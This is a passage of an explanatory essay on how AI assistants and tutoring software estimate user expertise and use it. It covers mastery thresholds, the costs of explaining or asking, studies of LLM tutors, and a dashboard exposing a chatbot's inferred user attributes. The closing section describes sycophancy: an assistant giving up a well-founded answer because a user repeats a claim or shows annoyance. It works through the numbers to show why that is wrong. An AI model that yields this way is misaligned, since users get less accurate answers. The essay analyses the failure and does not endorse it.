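A test that changes only one cue, such as the user's stated age, can't detect differences that arise through topics or writing style. If younger people get lower salary recommendations because they talk about looking for work, changing the stated age in a fixed conversation may show no difference. Detecting this problem requires adding the same question to the end of real conversations from people who have agreed to share their age or education.

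## Choosing whether to explain, ask or move on

An assistant with a fair and accurate estimate of what a user knows still has to decide what to do. If there is a 60% chance that a user understands p-values, the assistant could explain them, skip the explanation, or ask a question first. Tutoring software only has to choose between more practice and the next skill. It often uses a mastery threshold, the score above which it treats a knowledge component as known.

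### Where the 0.95 threshold came from

Many later systems adopted the 0.95 threshold from Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor, but other designers have used 0.8, 0.9 or a different threshold for each topic, according to Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery* (2025). Some tutoring systems require a certain number of right answers in a row instead of estimating a probability, according to Kelly, Wang and colleagues in *Defining Mastery*.

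Zhang and colleagues report that students in a poorly tuned system can spend up to 58% of their practice on skills they already know. They also describe simulations from 2017 that were used to find which threshold would make the software declare mastery closest to the moment a student acquired the skill. The best threshold ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the skill.

Corbett and Anderson had little chance to check their estimates against quiz results, because the final estimates were all between 0.95 and 1. Students who did well on the quiz had nearly the same estimates as those who did badly.

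### The same threshold in different models

A threshold of 0.80 can be lenient with one model and very strict with another. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, tested 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99 on four datasets. Their six models were BKT, performance factors analysis and four neural networks, including DKT. For each student and skill, they found the first point at which the model's output reached the threshold, and counted the student as ready to advance. These are the shares of student-skill sequences that reached 0.80 under three of the models:

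| Data | BKT | Performance factors analysis | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 88.9% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| EdNet (English test preparation) | 57.3% | 4.5% | under 1% |
| Junyi (school mathematics) | 98.6% | 57.0% | 4.7% |
| DBE-KT22 (university database course) | 66.7% | 56.0% | 100% |

This is partly because BKT outputs a mastery probability, while the other models predict responses. Meng and colleagues also smoothed the neural networks' predictions over time, which makes a brief peak less likely to reach the threshold.

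The database course showed the opposite pattern. Meng and colleagues attribute this to its small number of skills and to students' high success rate of 72%. But the success rate can't explain much, because students on Junyi got 70% of questions right, yet fewer than 5% of their sequences advanced under DKT.

BKT may also have been lenient because it fit the data poorly. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.57 on all four datasets, barely better than chance at predicting answers. On ASSISTments, the sequences that advanced under BKT did so after an average of only 1.4 answers, so at least 58% advanced after a single answer.

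Meng and colleagues checked whether students were ready to move on by looking at up to five answers each student gave after reaching the threshold. Raising BKT's threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed the share of right answers by no more than half a percentage point. The same change raised the share by 13 percentage points with DKT on ASSISTments. But a stricter threshold can produce such a gain just by selecting stronger students, even if nobody learns more.

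The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Meng and colleagues divided students into quarters by their earlier accuracy and found that stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between the strongest and weakest quarters. When the gap did narrow, it was partly because fewer weak students advanced, so the comparison left out those who were struggling most. In the most unequal case, sequences from the strongest quarter were 3.26 times as likely to advance as those from the weakest.

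The best threshold also depends on what a school values. Meng and colleagues gave each threshold a score of A − aP − c(1 − C). A is the share of right answers after advancing, P is the amount of practice beforehand on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the share of sequences that advance. The weights a and c reflect how much the school cares about avoiding extra practice and letting students advance.

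Suppose a stricter threshold raises A by 0.13 and lowers C by 0.80, and a is zero because the school doesn't mind extra practice. The change improves the score if c is 0.1, because the loss is 0.08, but worsens it if c is 0.2, because the loss is 0.16. Across 30 combinations of weights, the average best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the neural networks and from 0.50 to 0.89 for BKT.

All these results come from records of past practice, in which none of the thresholds was used to decide when a student advanced. They show which students a threshold would have held back, but not whether the extra practice would have helped them.

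### Whether extra practice helps later

Zhang and colleagues looked for a link between mastery in one lesson and performance in the next. They used data from 543 students of Rori, a mathematics tutor that children in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Each lesson has ten questions on one skill. Rori had no mastery threshold, so students could go on to the next lesson whatever their BKT estimate was.

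Students who finished a lesson with an estimate below 0.3 got 53% of the next lesson's questions right. Those between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69% right, and those at 0.98 or above got 83%. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that 0.98 may be a better threshold than 0.95.

The evidence for this is weak. Adjusting for differences between students and between problems shrank the gap between the top two bands from 14 percentage points to 4. The top band also includes students who passed 0.98 early in the lesson and kept answering correctly. A tutor with a threshold of 0.98 would have stopped them at that point, so their later results don't show how well students would do if they stopped there.

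A randomised experiment gives better evidence about the effect of a stricter rule. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, 2025) reports one on ALEKS, a learning system that many American schools and colleges use. ALEKS keeps a score for each topic. A right answer adds one point, or two if it follows another right answer, and a wrong answer usually subtracts one. For a random 5% of topics, students needed five points (at least three right answers) to reach mastery. For another 5%, they needed three points (at least two right answers).

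| | Three points needed | Five points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Topics that students mastered | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Average time on a topic | 5.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The stricter rule took 29% more time. When ALEKS later tested students on topics they had mastered, those who had needed five points scored almost 3 percentage points higher in the first week. After six weeks the difference was between 1 and 2 percentage points, and students were getting about 60% of these questions right. The benefit was larger for students who had got their first question on the topic wrong, starting at more than 4 percentage points, but it also shrank with time.

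Even these small differences may overstate the effect of practice, because slightly fewer students met the stricter rule, and those who did may have been stronger to begin with. But Matayoshi and colleagues measured only whether students remembered the same topic. Extra practice might help more with the next lesson, which Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Weighing the two mistakes

An assistant can set its own threshold by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Suppose that leaving out an explanation the user needs costs 9, and giving one the user doesn't need costs 1. The units don't matter, only the ratio. If p is the probability that the user already understands the idea:

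- Explaining has an expected cost of p × 1.
- Leaving the explanation out has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 9.

The assistant should leave out an explanation only if the probability that the user has mastered the concept is above M/(M + N), where M is the harm done by a missing explanation and N is the harm done by a needless one. The threshold is 0.9 if a missing explanation is nine times as harmful as a needless one, and 0.95 if it is 19 times as harmful. This is only a rough guide for tutors, because an extra exercise can also teach the student something and provide new evidence of what they know.

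The right ratio depends on what the user is doing. For someone curious about a news story, leaving out a needed explanation might be only twice as bad as giving a needless one, so the threshold would be 0.67. For someone about to publish a medical claim, the ratio could be 99 to 1 and the threshold 0.99. The same person could therefore need different answers at different times, even if the assistant's estimate of their expertise hasn't changed.

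An error in the estimate does harm only if it changes the decision. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant should explain whether it estimates the probability at 0.6 or 0.8. But if it estimates 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8, it will leave out the explanation, with an expected loss of 1.8 instead of the 0.8 expected from explaining.

Some answers depend on several ideas. If a user has a 95% chance of knowing each of three ideas, and these chances are independent, the chance that the user knows all three is only 86%. An assistant that checked each idea separately against a 90% threshold would explain none of them, although about one in seven such users couldn't follow the answer.

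### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant estimates from a user's earlier messages that the user has a 94% chance of understanding p-values. The user then writes that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. If this mistake divides the odds by ten, as in the earlier example, the probability that the user understands p-values falls to about 60%.

The assistant should correct the sentence in any case, but it has to decide whether to also explain how p-values work. With the values above, the expected loss is 0.6 if it explains at once and 3.6 if it leaves the explanation out.

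The assistant could instead ask a check question, meant to show what the user knows. Suppose the interruption adds a loss of 0.3, and the question has a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1. A right answer raises the mastery probability from 0.6 to 0.87, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.16. Both are below 0.9, so the assistant will explain either way, and asking the question only raises the total expected loss from 0.6 to 0.9.

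A question that is harder to guess can change the decision. With a guess rate of 0.02, 1,000 such users would answer as follows:

| | Understand p-values | Don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 540 | 8 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 392 |

A right answer now raises the probability to 0.985, so the assistant can leave out the explanation. Eight users miss an explanation they need, for a loss of 72, and 60 get one they don't need, for a loss of 60. Asking the questions adds 300, for a total of 432, or about 0.43 per user. Explaining at once has a loss of 0.6 per user, so asking first is better.

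In this example, the question is worth asking only if the guess rate is below about 7%. The slip rate matters less, because a slip leads only to a needless explanation. If the slip rate were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the total would rise to 0.55, and asking would still be slightly better than explaining at once.

Whether to ask also depends on the estimate beforehand. These are the expected costs for the question with a guess rate of 0.02 and a slip rate of 0.1:

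| Mastery probability | Explain | Leave out | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.30 | 0.46 | Explain |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.43 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Leave out |

Asking is best when the probability is between about 0.44 and 0.96. It reduces expected loss the most at 0.9, where explaining and not explaining have equal expected losses, rather than at 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain about the user.

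The decision also depends on how much the question disrupts the user. If the user is in a hurry and the interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, asking at a probability of 0.6 carries a total penalty of 0.63, so the assistant should explain without asking. If the answer will guide several later replies, the assistant interrupts once and benefits each time, so questions are more useful at the start of a long project than in a brief exchange.

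For the user with the p-value, "Do you know what a p-value is?" would be a poor question, because people who misunderstand p-values may sincerely answer yes. This one, which uses the earlier comparison of two drugs, should be harder to guess:

> "Your drug had already done well in two earlier trials. Suppose a trial of another drug, which nobody expected to work, also gave p = 0.03. How would the chance that this second drug does nothing compare with the chance for yours, and why?"

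Someone who understands p-values should say that the chance is higher for the second drug, because the p-value doesn't account for the earlier evidence. The assistant should require a reason, since a user could guess "higher" from the way the question contrasts the drugs. It should also ask the question before it explains, since an explanation raises the guess rate. To check whether the guess rate is as low as 2%, developers would have to try the question on people whose understanding they had tested in another way.

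### How often language models ask

Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*, compared language models with human tutors at Polygence, a company founded by Perczel and Chow that pairs students with tutors for research projects lasting several months. To test the models repeatedly, they trained another model on transcripts of real sessions to imitate particular students. Each language model then held 100 conversations with ten of these simulated students.

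When a project involved coding, the human tutors almost always checked whether the student could code. Most of the models checked only 50% to 80% of the time, although a few reasoning models did better. Despite these checks, about 20% of coding projects with human tutors still ran into problems with their scope or the student's skills.

Perczel and colleagues also measured how much each model learned about a student's background, including goals and motivation. Most models found 40% to 45% of what the student's original tutor had learned. The original tutor scores 100% by definition, and another tutor talking to the same student would have learned some different facts and scored lower, so the gap doesn't mean that human tutors are more than twice as good.

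The models asked enough questions overall, but when they asked any, they typically put three or four in one turn, compared with an average of 1.5 for the human tutors. In informal tests, Perczel and colleagues also found that the learning modes of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to use multiple-choice questions. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, far above the 7% limit in the p-value example.

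These models are now more than a year old, and the simulated students may differ from real ones. Asking was also unusually valuable in this comparison, because a student who can't code could waste months on the wrong project. An assistant that asked about coding experience in 60% of one-off bug-fix requests might be asking too often.

### Choosing a next step when the user's knowledge is certain

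An assistant can choose badly even when it knows exactly what the user understands. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) tested this separately by telling language models which tasks a student had mastered and asking what the student could learn next.

Knowledge space theory represents a subject as a set of tasks, some of which are prerequisites for others. A good next task is any that the student hasn't mastered but whose prerequisites they have. For example, suppose p-values require both conditional probability and null hypotheses, which don't require each other. A student who has mastered only conditional probability is ready for null hypotheses but not for p-values.

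Steiner and Hochweber used 23 tasks about linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, divided into four topics. These allowed 50 possible states of knowledge. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave 2,400 answers in September 2026, and an answer was correct only if it listed every sound next step and nothing else:

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
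| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the correct prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and all possible states of knowledge | 98.2% |

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 76% of the time when given only the descriptions. On average, about a fifth of the tasks the models recommended were not sound next steps, and the models left out about an eighth of the sound ones. Telling them to work out the prerequisites first made no clear difference overall, but accuracy on tasks about slopes fell from 36% to 26%. When the prompt supplied the prerequisites, it rose to 98%.

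Some of the disagreements may not be teaching mistakes, because the correct answers followed one curriculum's order, and a model that hasn't seen that curriculum might suggest another reasonable one. Inconsistency is harder to excuse. When Steiner and Hochweber listed the same tasks in a different order, the recommendations changed in about 15% of cases, though some of those changes may be random variation between answers.

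Developers who already have a list of prerequisites don't need a language model to choose the next step, because an ordinary program can do it without error. The model can then explain the options to the student. In an open conversation, an assistant has no list of prerequisites and doesn't know for certain what the user has mastered, so these results probably overstate how well it would choose.

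### Answers that avoid the choice

An assistant can often give a short answer, offer more detail, and let the user decide whether to read it. For the p-value, it could write: "If the drug did nothing, about 3% of trials would show a difference at least this large. That isn't the chance that the drug does nothing, and I can explain why if that's useful." This takes an expert a few seconds to read, and a beginner can ask for the explanation.

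Offering an explanation works only if the people who need it ask for it. Suppose reading the offer adds a loss of 0.1 for every user, the mastery probability is 0.6, and a missing explanation still adds a loss of 9. If 90% of the users who need the explanation ask for it, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.46, which is lower than for explaining to everyone. If only 80% ask, the expected loss is 0.82, which is higher. The 80% rate is plausible because people who misunderstand p-values often don't realise it.

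The short answer should therefore include the correction and leave only the background optional. If the correction prevents most of the harm, so that the penalty for missing the rest is 3 instead of 9, the expected penalty is 0.34 even if only 80% ask for more. The expected penalty would still be 0.60 for explaining at once, and it would be 0.38 for the check question. These figures are illustrative and assume that an explanation helps the people who need it.

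Getting models to be brief may take more than an instruction. The human tutors at Polygence averaged 72 words before letting the student speak, while most models wrote 150 to 300. Part of that difference may be because the tutors were talking and the models were writing. But when Polygence built its own tutor on GPT-4, months of work on the prompts did not reliably prevent long blocks of text. Training models on transcripts of human tutors shortened their replies.

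An assistant shouldn't make an explanation optional if the user's next decision depends on it. For example, if a user reads a p-value of 0.03 as "only a 3% chance" that a drug does nothing, and plans to cancel a further trial for that reason, the main answer has to explain why the p-value doesn't support that decision.

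## Whether matching answers to expertise helps, and who should control it

The penalties in those calculations, such as 9 for a missing explanation and 1 for a needless one, were illustrative. Educational psychologists have measured similar harms in experiments on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners makes learning harder for people who already know the material.

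### Why guidance can hinder experts

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. Organised knowledge in long-term memory, called schemas, eases this limit by letting a person treat many familiar items as one. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example of someone who can work out 25 × 25 × 4 more easily because they know the answer to 25 × 4.

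A beginner has no schema for a new kind of problem and has to search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves little working memory for learning. Step-by-step guidance makes the search unnecessary. An expert given the same guidance has to compare it with the method they already know, which takes up working memory and teaches them nothing.

Kalyuga describes an experiment in which people read extracts from Shakespeare's plays with or without a modern translation and notes beside each line. Novices learned more with the notes, while Shakespeare experts did better without them. Experts who had the notes couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations, and they reported a higher mental load.

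Sometimes help stops being useful as people gain expertise, without becoming harmful. Prompts helped psychology students who were new to writing learning journals, but by the second half of the semester, students with and without prompts learned equally well. Withdrawing the prompts as each student improved worked better than keeping them throughout. This is direct evidence for adapting to what a person can do, although it comes from a course where teachers could see each student's work.

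The most recent meta-analysis is by Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025). According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, it combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants:

- Learners with little prior knowledge did better with a lot of support than with a little, by 0.505 standard deviations.
- Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse with a lot of support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

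If scores follow a bell curve, learners with a lot of support would outscore learners with little support about 64% of the time among novices and 38% of the time among knowledgeable learners. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

These two numbers can replace the invented values of M and N. If M is 0.505 and N is 0.428, the threshold M/(M + N) is 0.54. If learning is the only goal, a tutor should therefore reduce its support once the estimated probability that a student is in the knowledgeable group passes 0.54, rather than waiting for it to reach 0.95.

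This threshold is rough, because the researchers in each study decided what counted as a lot of knowledge or support. It also applies only to learning. Even the learners with little support had something to learn from, so the experiments don't show how much harm results when an assistant leaves a false claim about a p-value unexplained and the user publishes it.

Knowing how much a person knows is much less useful without also knowing how they are being taught. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 8,776 results and found almost no average correlation between what people knew beforehand and how much they gained (−0.059). The results varied widely, which is consistent with prior knowledge helping under some kinds of teaching and hindering under others.

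### Satisfaction with Bing Copilot

Developers of assistants can measure whether users seem satisfied much more easily than whether they have learned anything. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated three things in each conversation on a five-level scale from novice to expert:

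- how much the user seemed to know, judging only from the user's messages
- how expert Copilot's replies were
- how expert a reader those replies seemed to be written for.

It rated 63.9% of users as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert. Copilot's replies were at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations. In 57.4% of conversations the replies seemed written for someone more expert than the user, and in 4.2% for someone less expert. Some of the apparent novices may have been experts who wrote briefly.

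A language model also estimated each user's satisfaction from the conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Users at every level tended to be more satisfied when the replies were proficient or expert. Satisfaction was lower when the user was more expert than the replies, and it was negative on average once the gap reached one level. The correlation between this gap and satisfaction was −0.29 on tasks that involved applying, analysing or creating something, but only −0.04 on simple tasks, such as recalling a fact.

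Palta and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are correlations. A vague or mistaken reply would get a low expertise rating and also annoy users, regardless of what they knew. Language models rated both expertise and satisfaction from the same text, which could strengthen the measured link. Even so, the expertise gap between user and assistant explained only 11% of the variation in satisfaction.

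The study also found that users wrote more when Copilot's level of expertise was close to their own. Palta and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement. It could equally mean that some users had to ask again.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to learning. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested people before and after they worked through competition mathematics problems with an assistant, and asked them to rate each conversation from 1 to 10. Among 123 participants, those who gave higher ratings tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27).

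This may be partly because advanced participants gave higher ratings and had less left to learn. But the correlation was also negative among intermediates alone (−0.36) and among novices (−0.21), although the novices' figure could be due to chance. Average gains were small in every group, so the tests may have been too coarse to measure learning well. Still, these results give a developer no reason to expect the best-rated assistant to be the one that teaches the most.

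### An experiment with 13 people

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adapting to expertise causes better results by giving the same people two versions of an assistant for a company's customer data software. The ordinary version answered everyone the same way. The personalised version gave novices more detail, examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more technical terms. The researchers supplied each person's expertise level, based on their role and experience, so the assistant didn't have to estimate it.

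Participants answered two sets of eight certification questions with ten minutes for each set, using a different version each time. A coin toss decided which version came first. These are the shares of correct answers on questions for which they consulted the assistant:

| Participants | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 4 intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
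| 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

Thirteen people with eight questions each give at most 104 answers per version, so the overall gain amounts to about four answers. Even if all 104 counted and were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 13 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 17-point gain. The drop among intermediates is less than two answers out of a possible 32, which is too small to need explaining. The experiment shows that a company can build such an assistant, but not whether it improves anyone's results.

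Participants' ratings were mixed too. They found the personalised version slightly more helpful, but also slightly harder to understand and more frustrating. Its answers to novices were longer and took more time to arrive, which matters in a ten-minute test. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, they preferred the personalised answer 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the measure. These percentages come from only 12 to 16 comparisons, but they suggest that time pressure can change which answer a person prefers.

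Inferring the novices' level from their messages would have made things worse. Many novices pasted in the exam questions, against instructions, so their messages were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms. An assistant relying on length and vocabulary could have given novices the short, technical answers meant for experts. Li and colleagues conclude that users should have some control, such as a switch for answer length, but they didn't test one.

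### Different models for different users

Most comparisons of language models give each model one overall score, which could hide a model that suits experts and overwhelms beginners. Lee and colleagues built their simulator, KnowSim, to measure this. It works in three steps:

1. A language model divides everything needed to understand an answer into about 10 to 30 ideas, and records which ideas depend on which others.
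2. Each simulated user starts in one of four states for each idea: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well. Novices know 10% of the ideas well at the start, and advanced users know 80%.
3. After each exchange, another model judges how well the assistant explained each idea. A good explanation moves the user up one state, unless the user lacks a prerequisite or has to deal with too much at once.

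The knowledge gain is the total number of steps that a user moves up. Overload compares the mental load of each exchange with the user's capacity, and 1 is the maximum. Here are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Gain, novices | Overload, novices | Gain, advanced | Overload, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 0.5 | 0.890 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 0.4 | 0.903 |
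| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 0.6 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.873 |

Simulated novices learned the most from DeepSeek V4 of all nine models, but it also came close to overloading them. Advanced users learned the most from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked only sixth for novices. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking itself is of little use now.

How much the best model varies with users' expertise depends on the measure. Advanced users had almost nothing left to learn, so the best and worst models for them differed by less than half a step. When Lee and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on four measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first for advanced users and tied for first for novices, while Claude Opus 4.7 was first for intermediates.

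The simulator also recorded why explanations failed. For novices, 65% of the ideas the assistants explained were wasted because the user lacked a prerequisite or had too much to absorb. For advanced users, 89% of the explained ideas were ones they already knew well. This is weak evidence of a serious failure to adapt, because advanced users knew 80% of the ideas from the start, so an assistant that chose ideas at random would do almost as badly.

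To check the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations with real people who used different models or teaching styles. The people's results differed by more than a negligible amount in 72 comparisons, and the simulated results differed in the same direction in 53 of them. The two matched in 23 of 25 comparisons for novices, but in only half of those for intermediates in mathematics. KnowSim therefore provides stronger evidence that assistants overload beginners than about what suits other users.

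### Letting students see the estimate

If an assistant's estimate may be wrong, one remedy is to show it to the person it describes. Designers of tutoring software have done this for decades with open learner models, which display the software's estimates to the student, often as a bar for each skill. Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues (2026), in *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education*, reviewed 26 studies and sorted the models by how much they let students do:

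- An inspectable model lets students look at the estimate but not change it.
- A negotiable model lets them dispute it. For example, a student states how confident they are about a topic, and the software adjusts its estimate or discusses the disagreement.
- An editable model lets them change or add to the record themselves.
- A persuasive or adaptive model uses the estimate to recommend what to do next.

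Studies of negotiable models reported that students became better at judging their own knowledge. Editable models were associated with more initiative and persistence, but Robles Mucho and colleagues warn in their review that students need guidance to avoid misjudgement and overconfidence. They summarised themes and did not combine the measured effects, so the size of these benefits is unclear.

Some experimental evidence about learning comes from *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017), which describes two classroom experiments with a total of 302 students, aged about 12 to 14, who were learning to solve equations. Some students could see the tutor's estimates of their skills, and some shared control with the tutor over which problem came next.

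In the first, smaller experiment, students who could see the estimates learned more, whether or not they shared control over the problems. In the second, seeing the estimates had no overall benefit but helped students who also shared control. The results don't fully agree, though it makes sense that an estimate is more useful to someone who can act on it.

The order of steps in this tutor may also matter. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes how students had to rate their own knowledge of each skill before they could see the tutor's estimate. The estimate then served as feedback on their self-ratings. If students saw the estimate first, many might just agree with it, and their ratings would give the tutor no new information.

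Giving users more control doesn't necessarily make them trust a system more. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them. Perhaps an assessment they could edit seemed less objective to them.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's assumptions

A tutor has an explicit estimate to display, but any assumptions a chatbot makes about a user are somewhere in its internal activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make these assumptions visible. They looked for assumptions about age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model that is now very old.

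The researchers had no real conversations labelled with user attributes such as age and gender, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had specified attributes. They added an unfinished sentence about the user's attribute to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at that point. The probes identified the attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

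The software used a second set of probes to change the model's behaviour, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations in ten layers to push them towards, say, "college-educated" or "low status". Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 could tell which answer was for which kind of user 93% to 100% of the time. Some changes were harmful. After the software set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

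The dashboard displayed the four readings beside the chat, and users could override each one. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Many enjoyed it, and some used it to uncover bias. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. When another participant set their status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to eight days. Five people found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and one pointed out that a poor user might not like having to mark themselves as poor to get a suitable answer.

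After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the readings were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

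Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little unless we know how well the text alone predicts the same thing. Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters and words from the same artificial conversations, with no access to the model's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, almost the same as the probes.

The cause is probably how Chen and colleagues made the conversations. A language model told to write as an elderly user will fill the text with clues to old age, which even a word count can detect. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to GPT-3.5's writing.

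Garg concludes that such conversations can't show whether the chatbot represents its user's attributes. The separate experiments that changed the activations do show that these patterns can affect answers. But pushing a model towards "low status" may simply introduce the idea of poverty into its reply, so the effect doesn't prove that the model had formed a belief about the user before the intervention.

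A dashboard for expertise would have the same weakness. If developers trained its probes on conversations in which a language model plays a novice or an expert, the display might only measure how closely a user's wording matches a stereotype of a novice or an expert. A better evaluation would use conversations with real people who had also taken a test of the subject, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text.

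### How much weight a correction deserves

Letting users override an assistant's estimate makes sense for an attribute like age or gender, because users know their own. But people's ratings of their own knowledge are often only weakly related to their test scores, so an assistant should take a user's correction about expertise seriously as evidence without assuming it is correct.

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the user with the false sentence understands p-values at 60%. The user sees this on a display and changes it to "I know this well". How much the correction should matter depends on how many people who misunderstand p-values would make it too:

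| The user says | If they understand p-values | If they don't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know this well" | 95% would say so | 80% would say so | 64% |
| "I know this well" | 95% would say so | 20% would say so | 88% |
| "I don't really know this" | 3% would say so | 30% would say so | 13% |

These percentages are invented, except for the 20%, which is roughly the share of low scorers who called themselves experts in the machine-learning survey described earlier. For p-values the true figure may be nearer 80%, because people who hold this misconception seldom realise it. Admitting to not knowing something is stronger evidence than claiming to know it, since few people who understand a subject would say they don't.

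The assistant should also avoid setting its estimate to 100%, which is what a user does by fixing a reading on Chen and colleagues' dashboard. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can lower a probability of 100%. If the user then misread three more p-values, the assistant would have to treat each error as a slip.

Users have much more authority over how they want an answer. If someone asks for two sentences, the assistant can keep the answer short without assuming they are an expert. Separate controls for estimated expertise and answer length would therefore be better than a single switch between "novice" and "expert". With a single switch, a busy beginner has to claim expertise to get a brief answer, and the assistant may then leave out things the beginner needs and remember the false level for later conversations.

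Users also know things about the evidence that the assistant can't see. A display could show the 60% estimate along with the sentence about the 3% chance, as the main reason for doubt. The user might reply that the sentence came from a colleague's draft, which they had pasted in to have checked. If that is true, the sentence isn't evidence of what the user knows, and the estimate should return to its earlier 94%. This correction doesn't depend on how well people judge their own knowledge, because the user only has to remember where the sentence came from.

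## Using expertise without giving in to the user

An assistant can use an estimate of a user's expertise to choose how to explain something, for example by leaving out a definition that a statistician already knows. It can also use the estimate to decide how much weight to give the user's claims when they disagree.

The first use changes the wording and detail of an answer but not its facts, while the second can change the answer itself. The second use is legitimate because people who know a subject are right about it more often. If a doctor says that the assistant has misread a blood test, the assistant should become less sure of its reading. Deference becomes sycophancy when the assistant defers more than the evidence supports.

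### How much a disagreement should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The assistant is 90% sure of A, and the user says B. How far the assistant's confidence should fall depends on how often this user is right about such questions. Over 1,000 questions of this kind, A is right 900 times and B 100 times:

| | User right 70% of the time | User right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
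| User says B, but A is right | 270 | 45 |
| User says B, and B is right | 70 | 95 |
| Chance that A is right when the user says B | 79% | 32% |

Disagreement from the less reliable user should lower the assistant's confidence in A from 90% to about 79%, so the assistant should keep its answer. Disagreement from the more reliable user should lower it to about 32%, so the assistant should switch to B.

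If a is the assistant's initial confidence in A and r is the user's accuracy, the assistant's confidence after the user disagrees is a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]. This is 50% when r equals a, so the assistant should change its answer only if the user's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

The calculation assumes that the assistant's 90% is well calibrated and that the user is equally accurate whether A or B is right. It also assumes independence, meaning that once the right answer is known, the assistant's opinion gives no further information about what the user will say. This fails if both learned from the same mistaken source, if the user is repeating something the assistant said earlier, or if the same questions are hard for both. A user who is right 95% of the time overall may be much less reliable on the questions where the assistant is wrong.

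### Repetition, annoyance and credentials

If the user says B three times, an assistant that treats each statement as new evidence will lower its confidence in A from 90% to 79%, then 62%, then 41%. It will switch to B although it learned nothing after the first statement. Someone who believes B will usually repeat it whether or not B is true, so the second and third statements should hardly change the estimate.

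Annoyance is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose 60% of users who are right get annoyed when the assistant contradicts them, and so do 50% of those who are wrong. The annoyance then lowers the assistant's confidence only from 79% to 76%.

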